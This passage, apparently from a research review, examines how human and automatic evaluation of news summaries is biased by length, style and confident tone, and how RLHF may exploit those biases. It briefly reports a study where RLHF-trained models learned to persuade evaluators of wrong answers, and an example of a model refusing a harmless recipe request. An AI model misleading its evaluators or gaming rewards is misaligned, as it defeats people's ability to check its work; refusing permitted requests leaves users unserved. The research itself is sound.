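In the fourth protocol, ACU matching, the researchers wrote the units, which took two to five minutes per reference, and the workers did the matching.

One of their examples is a football match between Arsenal and Chelsea. According to the reference, Chelsea got no penalty when the Arsenal goalkeeper, David Ospina, crashed into Oscar inside the box, and Didier Drogba replaced the Brazilian at half-time. This gives nine units, such as "Oscar is Brazilian" and "Didier Drogba replaced Oscar". The summary from BRIO, a system trained on CNN/DM, matched seven of them, and GPT-3's matched three. GPT-3's summary doesn't name Ospina, so it got no credit for his being a goalkeeper, and it mentions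 that Oscar had to leave the match but not that he left at half-time. It also reports a possible concussion and the view of television pundits that the collision deserved a penalty, but neither point counted because neither is in the reference.

The workers scored GPT-3's summary higher than BRIO's, by 3.66 to 3.33 without the article and by 4.00 to 3.33 with it. When they compared each summary with the reference, they scored BRIO's higher, by 3.66 to 3.33. A reader might reasonably agree with either result, since a possible concussion is arguably bigger news than the substitute's name.

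### Scores with and without the article

The table gives correlations between the systems' average scores. The ACU scores here include a penalty for summaries longer than the reference.

| | Without the article | With the article | Against the reference | ACU, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | – | 0.926 | −0.061 | 0.048 |
| With the article | 0.926 | – | −0.247 | −0.093 |
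| Against the reference | −0.061 | −0.247 | – | 0.762 |
| Average length | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 | −0.296 |

Although there are only twelve systems, the correlation of 0.926 is too high to be due to chance. If we treat the systems as a random sample, its 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.98. The interval for the correlation of −0.247 runs from about −0.72 to 0.38, so that figure is not good evidence that the article-based and reference-based scores conflict.

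Annotators also agreed more when they had not read the article. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.35 for scores without the article and 0.22 for scores with it. It was 0.27 for comparisons with the reference and 0.76 for ACU matching, where the questions are much narrower. This may be because annotators who had read the article disagreed about which points mattered, while those who saw only the summary could form similar impressions of its text.

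Averaging each system's scores over 100 articles removes whatever is particular to one article and leaves the system's habits, such as its style and usual length. Among summaries of the same article, the correlation between scores with and without the article was lower, at 0.526, but scores for individual summaries are also much noisier than system averages. If we read alpha as the reliability of a single rating, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.61 without the article and 0.46 with it. Two scores that measured the same thing would then correlate at only about 0.53, so the measured correlation is almost as high as the noise allows. This comparison overstates the agreement if the same people gave both ratings, since their personal tastes would raise the measured correlation.

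Annotators' personal tastes seem to have affected their scores. The researchers looked at four annotators who had each rated summaries of about 20 articles, both with and without access to the article. An annotator's scores with the article had an average correlation of 0.404 with the same person's scores without it, but only 0.188 with the other annotators' scores with it. The correlations compare summaries of the same article, so a general tendency to give high marks would not explain this result, but remembering a summary from the earlier task might. The sample is also very small, and a personal standard, such as a preference for short sentences, is not necessarily a bad one.

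Pooling many annotators' choices would partly cancel out such personal tastes, but the high correlation between system averages suggests that annotators shared many of them.

### How much of the conflict is about length

The systems' summaries averaged between 55 and 78 words, all longer than the reference average of 54.9. Annotators gave higher scores to systems that wrote more. This could be a bias, or longer summaries could have contained more of what mattered. The ACU scores are some evidence for the second explanation. Before the length penalty, a system's ACU score and its average length have a correlation of about 0.76, so systems that wrote more tended to include more of the facts that editors had chosen.

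The penalty removes most of this advantage. It multiplies a summary's ACU score by

exp( min( 0, (1 − length / reference length) / α ) )

with α set to 2 for CNN/DM. A summary 41% longer than its reference keeps about 81% of its score. The longest-winded system, GSum, has an unpenalised score of 44.5 out of 100, and the tersest, GLOBAL, has 36.4. After the penalty they have 34.9 and 34.1. The researchers chose α to make the score uncorrelated with length across individual summaries.

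The length-normalised ACU scores don't track the article-based scores largely because annotators who read the article rewarded length, while the researchers had tuned the ACU score to remove the effect of length. ACU scores without the length penalty rise strongly with length, as do the article-based scores. If the 100 articles are typical of the 500 for which the researchers collected ACU scores, the correlation between these two sets of scores must be at least 0.35.

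We can also ask how the scores would be related among systems of equal length, using partial correlations calculated from the table above.

| Pair of scores | Correlation | Correlation at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Without the article and with it | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| With the article and against the reference | −0.25 | 0.58 |
| With the article and normalised ACU | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Without the article and against the reference | −0.06 | 0.86 |
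| Without the article and normalised ACU | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The right-hand figures are rough, and the second and third could easily be zero. Still, at equal length, the protocols no longer disagree about which systems are better. More surprisingly, annotators who had seen neither the article nor the reference scored systems much like those who compared summaries with the reference. The first group couldn't check the content, so the scores probably agree because systems that write clear, complete news prose also tend to pick the right facts.

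An annotator preference that doesn't depend on the source can therefore still be a useful guide to quality. It is unreliable for training, because a policy can learn to write clear prose without choosing better facts. In the earlier formula for a hurried annotator's best guess, a person without the article has w = 0 for coverage and must rely entirely on features visible in the summary. The RoSE scores suggest that w was also close to 0 for many people who had the article.

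### GPT-3 came first with annotators and last on matched facts

The researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-3, which received only an instruction to summarise, and T0, a model trained on many tasks including summarisation. They compared these with BRIO and BART, both trained on CNN/DM.

| Source of summaries | Average words | Share of ACUs matched | Without the article | With the article | Against the reference |
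|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 0.268 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 |
| BART | 69.5 | 0.367 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 0.429 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 0.295 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 |
| References | 54.9 | – | 2.85 | 2.94 | – |

Length can't fully explain GPT-3's high ratings, since BART's summaries had the same average length and annotators rated them lower. On a five-point scale, GPT-3 led BART by 0.14 points when annotators scored summaries without the article and by 0.24 points when they had it. If annotators had liked GPT-3's style but then found its content lacking, the lead should have shrunk once they could read the article. It grew instead, though the differences are small.

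GPT-3's last place on ACUs is also weak evidence of poor coverage. BART and BRIO had learned from thousands of CNN/DM references which facts the editors tend to choose. As far as outside researchers know, GPT-3 had no such training. The ACU score therefore partly measures how well a model has learned to predict the editors' choices, and a summary gets no credit for equally important facts that the editors left out.

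### Did human feedback produce the preference?

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* states in its abstract that models adjusted by human feedback "may overfit unconstrained human evaluation", meaning evaluation that asks for a general opinion without tying it to a specific standard. The results are compatible with this claim but don't test it, because the researchers trained no model and so could not compare annotators' ratings before and after training on feedback. GPT-3 differed from BART in size, training text and instructions as well as in its use of human feedback, and any of these differences could have made its summaries more appealing.

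The version of GPT-3 that the RoSE researchers used, text-davinci-002, was trained with human feedback but not with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation lists it among the models trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The RoSE appendix describes this training data correctly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model for the next version, text-davinci-003.

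Imitating only top-rated outputs can amplify an annotator preference almost as much as reinforcement learning does. In the worked example, annotators' preference is quality plus 0.3 times length. If developers keep the 10% of summaries that annotators like best and train a model to reproduce them perfectly, average length rises by 1.24 standard deviations and quality by 0.37, at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning raised them by 1.5 and 0.45 at about the same divergence. With either method, half of the gain in approval comes from length. OpenAI has not published the share of outputs that earned a 7, so the 10% is invented, and noise in the ratings would reduce both increases. The correction therefore doesn't rule out the suspicion about GPT-3, which remains unconfirmed.

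*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Mechanical Turk workers rated summaries from ten language models, including GPT-3 before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow written requests). The tuned model, Instruct Davinci, appears to be text-davinci-002. Workers marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for CNN/DM.

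| Source of summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction only | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, with five example summaries | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Smallest tuned GPT-3 (350 million parameters), instruction only | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 |
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |

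Tuning raised the share of faithful summaries from 0.76 to 0.99. Annotators sometimes miss factual errors, but a preference for the tuned model's style is unlikely to explain all of such a large improvement on a question about the article. Much of the improvement came from following the instruction, which the untuned model often ignored, writing something irrelevant instead. Showing the untuned model five examples brought its ratings most of the way to the tuned model's. The tuned model still led by 0.20 points for coherence and 0.26 for relevance, which could reflect annotators' taste for its style, better summaries, or both.

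### The case against the references

ACU scores depend on the quality of the reference summaries, and there is plenty of evidence that those on CNN/DM are poor. OpenAI's closely supervised annotators had already preferred the first three sentences of the article to them. In the ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues, the references scored below BRIO on all three measures, although BRIO was trained on such references. The references' average faithfulness of 0.84 means that in about one judgement in six, the annotator found a claim that the article didn't support. An accurate summary won't match an ACU based on such a claim.

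The references are even less faithful on XSum, the BBC dataset, where they score 0.37. XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article, so the summary often contains details missing from the remaining text. When Zhang and colleagues put five of these references into Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, the faithfulness of its summaries fell from 0.97 to 0.77, while their coherence rating rose from 4.41 to 4.83. A model can evidently pick up the references' faults from five examples, and annotators asked about coherence won't penalise those faults.

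Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, used no reference summaries. They collected 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, published from March to June 2022, so that no system could have been trained on them as part of the standard datasets. For each news source, sixty people recruited online each read five articles with summaries by text-davinci-002, BRIO and T0, and picked the best and the worst summary. The table gives the percentage of articles for which at least two of the article's three annotators made each choice.

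| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | BBC, best | BBC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |

On the older datasets, GPT-3 scored more than 7 points below BRIO on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference.

Goyal and colleagues deliberately did not define a good summary. They asked annotators which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web, but also told them to check facts carefully and mark down errors. This is close to what the RoSE researchers call unconstrained evaluation. The two teams disagree less about the facts than about how to judge a summary. A widely shared taste for readable prose belongs in q if the aim is to please people who browse the news, and by that standard GPT-3 deserved to win. If the aim is to convey the article's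 main points, annotators' approval is good evidence only to the extent that they checked the article, and the RoSE scores give reason to doubt that they did so thoroughly.

Goyal and colleagues also tested for an effect of length. GPT-3's CNN summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's on average. Across articles, the difference in length had a correlation of 0.17 with the difference in votes. For the BBC articles, where T0 was the runner-up, the correlation was 0.02. Even at 0.17, length accounts for only about 3% of the variation in votes. This doesn't contradict the 0.875 from RoSE, which compares averages for 12 systems. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between individual summaries, so a weak but steady preference becomes visible. Goyal and colleagues' impression was that GPT-3's summaries held about as much information as the others but were wordier and easier to read.

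The preference for GPT-3 was not universal. All three annotators agreed that its summary was best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% of the CNN articles, at least one annotator chose BRIO's.

### Better human summaries at the same length

If the references lost because they were poor, good human summaries should do better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiring six freelance writers, chosen through a trial on five articles. They paid $4 for each summary of around 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes to write. To control for length, they asked Instruct Davinci for 25 words to get about 50, because it kept exceeding its word limits.

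Mechanical Turk workers rated a sample of the freelancers' summaries 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, averaged over the two datasets. Instruct Davinci's summaries scored 4.26 and 4.40, and the original references scored 3.59 and 3.45. Six other annotators, one of whom had also been a writer, then compared 100 pairs of freelancer and Instruct Davinci summaries. The freelancers' summaries averaged 53 words and the model's 52. Overall, the annotators liked the two equally.

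So the annotators didn't dislike human writing in general. Much of GPT-3's large lead over the references in RoSE probably came from the references being weak, and some perhaps from GPT-3's summaries being 15 words longer. Annotators could still have preferred GPT-3's style despite the tie, because the freelancers' summaries may have been better in other ways that offset this preference.

Annotators barely agreed on these overall preferences, with an alpha of 0.07. They agreed much more (0.32) on which summary contained more facts, so carelessness probably does not explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues concluded that each annotator had a stable preference of their own. A reward model trained on such choices would have few shared preferences to learn, and optimising against it would mostly amplify noise or the preferences of whoever had labelled the most pairs.

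Like OpenAI's 2019 models, Instruct Davinci copied heavily from the articles. Its summaries copied runs of about 12 words on average, compared with two for the freelancers, who never copied a whole sentence. The annotator who had also been a writer paraphrased heavily when writing, yet preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see a gap between how people write and what they approve of, and suggest that learning from ratings might exploit it. With 100 pairs, though, a person with no preference would choose the model's summaries at least 57% of the time about one time in ten.

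Zhang and colleagues also responded to the RoSE proposal, arguing that treating references as the truth may be too restrictive when even well-paid writers don't clearly beat a language model. But they found that better references make better measures. On XSum, systems' ROUGE-L scores correlated negatively with faithfulness when computed against the original references, and clearly positively when computed against the freelancers' summaries. Better references could improve ACU scores too. Zhang and colleagues released the freelancers' summaries, so researchers could write ACUs from them and see whether GPT-3 still came last.

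### Choosing an automatic judge

The dispute also affects automatic evaluation, because developers choose automatic measures by how well the measures agree with human scores. Across the 12 systems in RoSE, ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores when annotators compared summaries with a reference summary, and −0.21 when they compared them with the article.

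The RoSE researchers used G-Eval, which prompts a GPT model for a score, to rate how far a summary covered the information in the reference. They then compared its scores with unpenalised ACU scores on CNN/DM. With GPT-4, G-Eval ranked whole systems about as well as ROUGE-1 (0.78 against 0.79), but it was much worse at ranking summaries of the same article (0.27 against 0.47). With GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.41 for systems and 0.16 for summaries. These methods had done well on SummEval's human ratings, so their success on one kind of human judgement did not carry over to another. Both GPT models date from early 2023, and newer ones may well count facts more reliably.

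Ratings without a reference separated the 12 systems more readily than reference-based scores did, even though individual annotators agreed less. This apparent advantage could come from a preference for longer summaries, which would favour the same systems on every article and so show up clearly in the averages. Statistically significant differences between systems can therefore still reflect a bias that annotators share.

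The RoSE paper surveyed 55 summarisation papers from major conferences in 2022. Of the 39 that used human judges, 12 reported how well the judges agreed, and none calculated whether it had enough examples to detect a real difference. When two systems are one or two ROUGE points apart, comparing their ACU scores on 100 articles would detect the difference only about 20% of the time. Using 500 articles would raise this to about 50%.

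To limit the influence of taste, the RoSE researchers recommend stating in advance what a summary should contain and how long it may be, then judging it against those requirements. Zhang and colleagues would go further and evaluate summaries within a particular application, where the readers' needs leave annotators less room for their own tastes.

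## Confident wording and factual errors

Annotators can judge how confident a text sounds, like how long it is, without checking the source, so a hurried annotator may treat a confident tone as a sign that the text is right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Only one of their three tasks was summarisation, using news articles from Curation Corpus. The others were writing product descriptions from specifications and answering "how to" questions.

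### What an overall rating leaves out

In their first experiment, crowdworkers judged 900 texts, some written by people and the rest by four language models (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Command). One group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, which are false statements regardless of what the source says, and inconsistencies, which misrepresent the source. A summary that repeats an article's mistake therefore has a factual error but no inconsistency.

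Hosking and colleagues then used lasso regression to predict the first group's ratings from the second group's error marks. This method shrinks every weight towards zero and drops the weakest predictors. Each weight estimates how much the rating falls when that type of error is present.

| Error | Fall in overall rating |
|---|---|
| Refuses a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Wrong format or length | 0.76 |
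| Irrelevant material | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Inconsistency with the source | 0.21 |
| Self-contradiction, poor fluency, harmful content, exceeding a chatbot's role | 0 |

Misrepresenting the source lowered a text's rating less than a quarter as much as refusing the task. The lasso is unlikely to have caused this difference, because it shrinks the weights of rare errors most, and refusals were rarer (about 2% of texts, against 6% that misrepresented the source).

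The figure for inconsistency is less reliable than the others, however. When Hosking and colleagues left irrelevance out of the regression, the weight on inconsistency rose from 0.21 to 0.48. Crowdworkers seem to have marked many of the same texts for both errors, so the regression could not cleanly separate their effects. The result is also an average over three tasks, and a product description offers less source text to misrepresent than a news article does.

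The weights also depend on crowdworkers noticing the errors. If they overlook most false statements, the regression compares texts with a noticed error to a mixture of accurate texts and texts with unnoticed errors. It therefore underestimates how much factual errors would matter to a reader who spotted them.

### Errors that annotators missed in assertive text

To find out how many errors crowdworkers overlooked, the researchers had models write 1,500 new texts for the same three tasks, with Llama 2 13B Chat replacing the human writers. They gave the models a hidden instruction to be assertive ("as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic"), to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. For a fifth set of texts, they gave no such instruction. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table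 gives the percentage of texts with each error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

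Of the first three sets, the researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive texts and a fifth of it for texts with no special instruction.

These rates come from combining four crowdworkers' marks by majority, with ties counting as half, so an error that only one of them noticed doesn't count. If all errors were equally hard to spot and nobody marked an error that wasn't there, a single crowdworker would have noticed about 18% of the factual errors in assertive texts and 30% in the uninstructed ones. OpenAI usually collected one judgement per pair of summaries, so the individual rate is more relevant to training.

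Crowdworkers had little time to check facts, although the instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes per pair reading the source material and both texts, checking for every kind of error and looking up any facts.

The researchers' counts are small. Their percentages correspond to factual errors in about 14 of 57 assertive texts, 12 of 59 uninstructed ones and 6 of 48 cautious ones. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is 17 points wider for assertive than for cautious texts, a little over two standard errors. It is only 6 points wider for assertive than for uninstructed texts, which could easily be chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

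Some of the factual errors that crowdworkers marked in the cautious texts may have been complaints about the tone. Crowdworkers were probably not more skilled at finding errors in these texts, since they also marked 9.0% of them for wrong format or length, while the researchers marked only 4.2%. In the first experiment, crowdworkers marked texts that answered a different request as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. People seem to form a general impression first and let it influence the specific marks.

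A tone that hides errors also weakens the incentive to avoid them. Suppose that an error lowers the overall rating by 0.35 points, but only if crowdworkers notice it. They noticed errors in assertive texts so rarely that a factual error there would lower the rating by about 0.03 points on average. A reward model trained on such ratings would hardly penalise the error.

Crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. If texts in complex language do contain fewer errors, annotators have some justification for favouring it.

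### Does training on preferences make models more assertive?

Annotators gave the assertive texts an average rating of 3.84, the uninstructed ones 3.75 and the cautious ones 2.95. Part of this drop for cautious texts comes from refusals rather than tone, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals have a weight of 0.95 in the regression, so the extra refusals explain about 0.2 of the 0.8-point drop, or somewhat more if the lasso shrank that weight.

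The instruction also asked the model to sound "defensive" and "unfamiliar with the topic", which is a poor way to summarise an article that the reader can see. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that annotators dislike appropriate hedges such as "may" or "in this sample".

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 across texts. Under the normal model in the worked example, training that raised approval by one standard deviation would then raise assertiveness by 0.68 standard deviations. As with length, this rise would not by itself show that annotators liked assertiveness for its own sake. The correlation is probably lower among ordinary outputs, because the experiment deliberately included very cautious ones.

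Hosking and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing models. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat was the most assertive and Command 52B the least. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF on a large collection of human preferences. The researchers suggest that this training improved its quality but may have increased its assertiveness even more.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models' training is not directly comparable. Command had also learned from human preference scores, but they emphasise that RLHF trained Llama 2 on its own newly written outputs, while Command's fine-tuning did not do the same. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using preferences, and the models also differed in size and training data. The researchers recommend repeating it with models that start from the same base. Two of the three worked for Cohere,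 which makes Command.

In the paper's own example, when asked how to make sloe gin, Llama 2 with no special instruction warned that doing so might be illegal and gave no recipe, while Command gave one. Preference training can evidently make a model more reluctant in some situations, perhaps because annotators also reward safety, even if its tone is more assertive on average.

A more direct test, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), used question answering and programming rather than summarisation. Training on human feedback led models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

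### Faithfulness before and after training

Ziegler and colleagues checked small samples of summaries for accuracy. Preference training greatly improved accuracy when the policy learned to copy from the source text, but when the policy kept rephrasing, the gain was small enough that it could have been chance.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, removed annotators' preferences from the reward altogether. They used a classifier that estimates the probability P that a summary follows from its article, a relation called textual entailment. The policy's reward was

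(1 − α) log P − α log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where α sets the strength of the KL penalty. By the earlier formula for the best policy, full optimisation multiplies each summary's probability by P to the power (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.1 this power is 9, so a summary with P = 0.5 becomes 512 times less likely relative to one that certainly follows from the article. At α = 0.2 the power is 4 and the factor is 16.

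The starting model was an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained to imitate the summaries in XSum, many of which contain details that are not in the article. Three raters judged each system's summaries of 100 articles by answering narrow yes-or-no questions, with even a slight fault counting as a no. All figures except length are percentages.

| Source of summaries | Supported by the article (raters) | Supported by the article (classifier) | Important content (raters) | Concise (raters) | Average length (tokens) |
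|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 23.6 | – | 62.6 | 30.3 | – |
| Supervised model | 27.3 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6 | 94.7 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

The classifier marked many more summaries as supported than the raters did, but this gap did not grow much with training. From the supervised model to the policy with α = 0.1, the share of supported summaries rose by 31 points according to the classifier and 29 according to the raters. A policy exploiting the classifier's errors would have raised the classifier's figure much more than the raters'.

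The remaining errors reflected the classifier's weaknesses. Of 39 summaries that most raters considered unsupported, 28 had a local fault, usually an added name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although his job wasn't in the article. He had held that job, and the classifier may have relied on facts from its training instead of the article.

An entailment reward also biases a policy towards saying less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classification changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. The policy had dropped a detail in 27 of them and made a detail vaguer in 13, for example by writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of landing in Florida. The policy with α = 0.1 wrote summaries 18% shorter than the supervised model's, but raters were more likely to say that they contained the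 important content. The same bias ruined a much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, whose summaries ended up half as long as the references.

Roit and colleagues also scored summaries that OpenAI had released from its 2020 RLHF policy. On TL;DR, the classifier labelled 94.6% of them as supported, compared with 94.1% for Roit and colleagues' own supervised model and 99.4% for their entailment-trained policy. Matching the supervised model's score is a reasonable result, because OpenAI's summaries were about a third longer and so had more opportunities for error.

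The comparison between OpenAI's policy and Google's supervised model is not evidence that RLHF left faithfulness unchanged, because the policy did not start from that model. A proper test would use the same classifier to score summaries from OpenAI's own supervised model. Even then, the classifier might not detect a small loss of accuracy, because it was lenient on XSum.

### Summaries that overgeneralise research

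A summary can also mislead by stating a finding more broadly than its source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most of the summaries were of abstracts from leading medical and scientific journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described whole categories without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

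The table gives the number of texts with a generalised conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. Some models also received a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Source of text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
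| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to draw a generalised conclusion. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds.

Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles, then compared the results with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts were writing for other specialists, and people writing press releases might generalise more.

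Some changes are serious. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. Others are slight. An abstract on coffee said that drinking it "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were true. They judged the summaries against the original text because a user who asks for a summary has not asked for new conclusions.

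They also point out that the broader claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A summary can therefore apply a finding to too many people without sounding assertive, so Hosking and colleagues' result does not directly explain why these models overgeneralise.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest RLHF as one possible cause of overgeneralisation, since annotators may favour confident, widely applicable answers and give lower ratings to precise but complicated ones. They see some support in ChatGPT-4.5, which generalised less than most of the other recent models and was still a "research preview". But that label does not indicate how much preference training a model has had. Claude 2 is a counterexample to any simple version of this explanation. Anthropic had trained it on human preferences too, yet when summarising 200 abstracts it broadened the conclusions of 10 and narrowed those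 of 13.

The newer Claude models are less clearly exceptions than the paper implies. The paper reports no significant difference between their summaries and the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed only 2. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the model were equally likely to broaden or narrow a conclusion.

Other explanations do not involve annotators. Scientists often overgeneralise in their own papers, and models may learn to do the same from those texts. *Generics in science communication* (2026) proposes that models interpret generic statements, such as "parental warmth is protective", more broadly than their authors intend. That could explain exaggeration when the source uses a generic, but the most common change in Peters and Chin-Yee's data was from a quantified claim to a generic one.

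A study of finished chatbots cannot show which stage of training causes overgeneralisation. To test whether RLHF is responsible, researchers would need to compare summaries of the same abstracts from versions of one model saved immediately before and after preference training. If the later version overgeneralised more, they would still need to check whether the preference for broader claims came from the annotators or arose in the reward model.

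## Experiments that isolate or correct the bias

Training a policy on a reward that measures only length can show how much of RLHF's measured gain depends on length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go*, using three datasets, none of which involves summarisation. WebGPT has questions with long answers that people compared. Stack has technical questions, with readers' upvotes in place of annotators' choices. RLCD has conversations with machine-written replies, where the "worse" reply came from a model prompted, for example, to be unhelpful.

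The length-only reward for an answer y was

1 − | length of y / L − 1 |

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at the target and falls on either side of it. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on this reward, with the usual KL penalty, and others on a normal reward model. As a further comparison, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The judge was AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which chose between each system's answers and the starting model's on 500 questions per setting.

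| System | WebGPT tokens | WebGPT win rate | Stack tokens | Stack win rate | RLCD tokens | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | – | 203 | – | 59 | – |
| Normal reward model | 230 | 58% | 257 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118 | 56% | 252 | 59% | 98 | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 248 | 58% | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 | 48% | 249 | 57% | 117 | 52% |

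The length-only reward recovered six of the eight points that normal RLHF gained on WebGPT, and all of the gain in the other two settings. This reward contains no information about whether an answer is correct or helpful, so the preference data added almost nothing as measured by this judge.

However, length alone did not determine the judge's preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the length-trained policy's answer but did no better than the starting model's. Training for length must have also changed something else in the answers that the judge preferred. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy reached its target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, most of the gain disappeared in the same two settings, which fits this explanation.

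They also estimated how much of the increase in reward from normal RLHF would remain at equal length. They sorted answers by length into 20-token groups and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Only about 2% of the increase remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting model already wrote answers close to the maximum length. The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

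These shares are much smaller than the share in OpenAI's 2020 length-adjusted comparison, where about two thirds of the policy's improvement over its supervised model remained. But OpenAI adjusted human choices, while Singhal and colleagues adjusted the reward model's scores. The tasks also differ, since OpenAI's summaries had a narrow range of acceptable lengths.

### Where the reward models learned it

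Human annotators chose the longer WebGPT answer in only 55.7% of pairs, about as often as on TL;DR. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

This doesn't necessarily mean it overvalued length. A reward model that correctly learned the annotators' slight preference for length, but learned little about quality, would also score summaries mostly by length. Length likewise dominated in the worked example when the candidates hardly differed in quality, and a reward model that cannot recognise quality scores all candidates as if they hardly differed in it.

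Singhal and colleagues found some evidence that reward models may learn to favour length from a small number of easy pairs and learn little from the rest. They tracked the models' predictions over several passes through the training data. For most pairs, the models never became confident either way. When the models did become confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, and they did so even in most of their confident mistakes.

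One remedy is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer and shorter answers won equally often. Another is to add artificial pairs in which an answer to the right question is preferred to an answer to a different question, even if the first answer lost its original comparison. This second remedy is particularly relevant to input-agnostic preferences, because a reward model that ignores the question can't learn to tell such pairs apart. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and its correlation with length.

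| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
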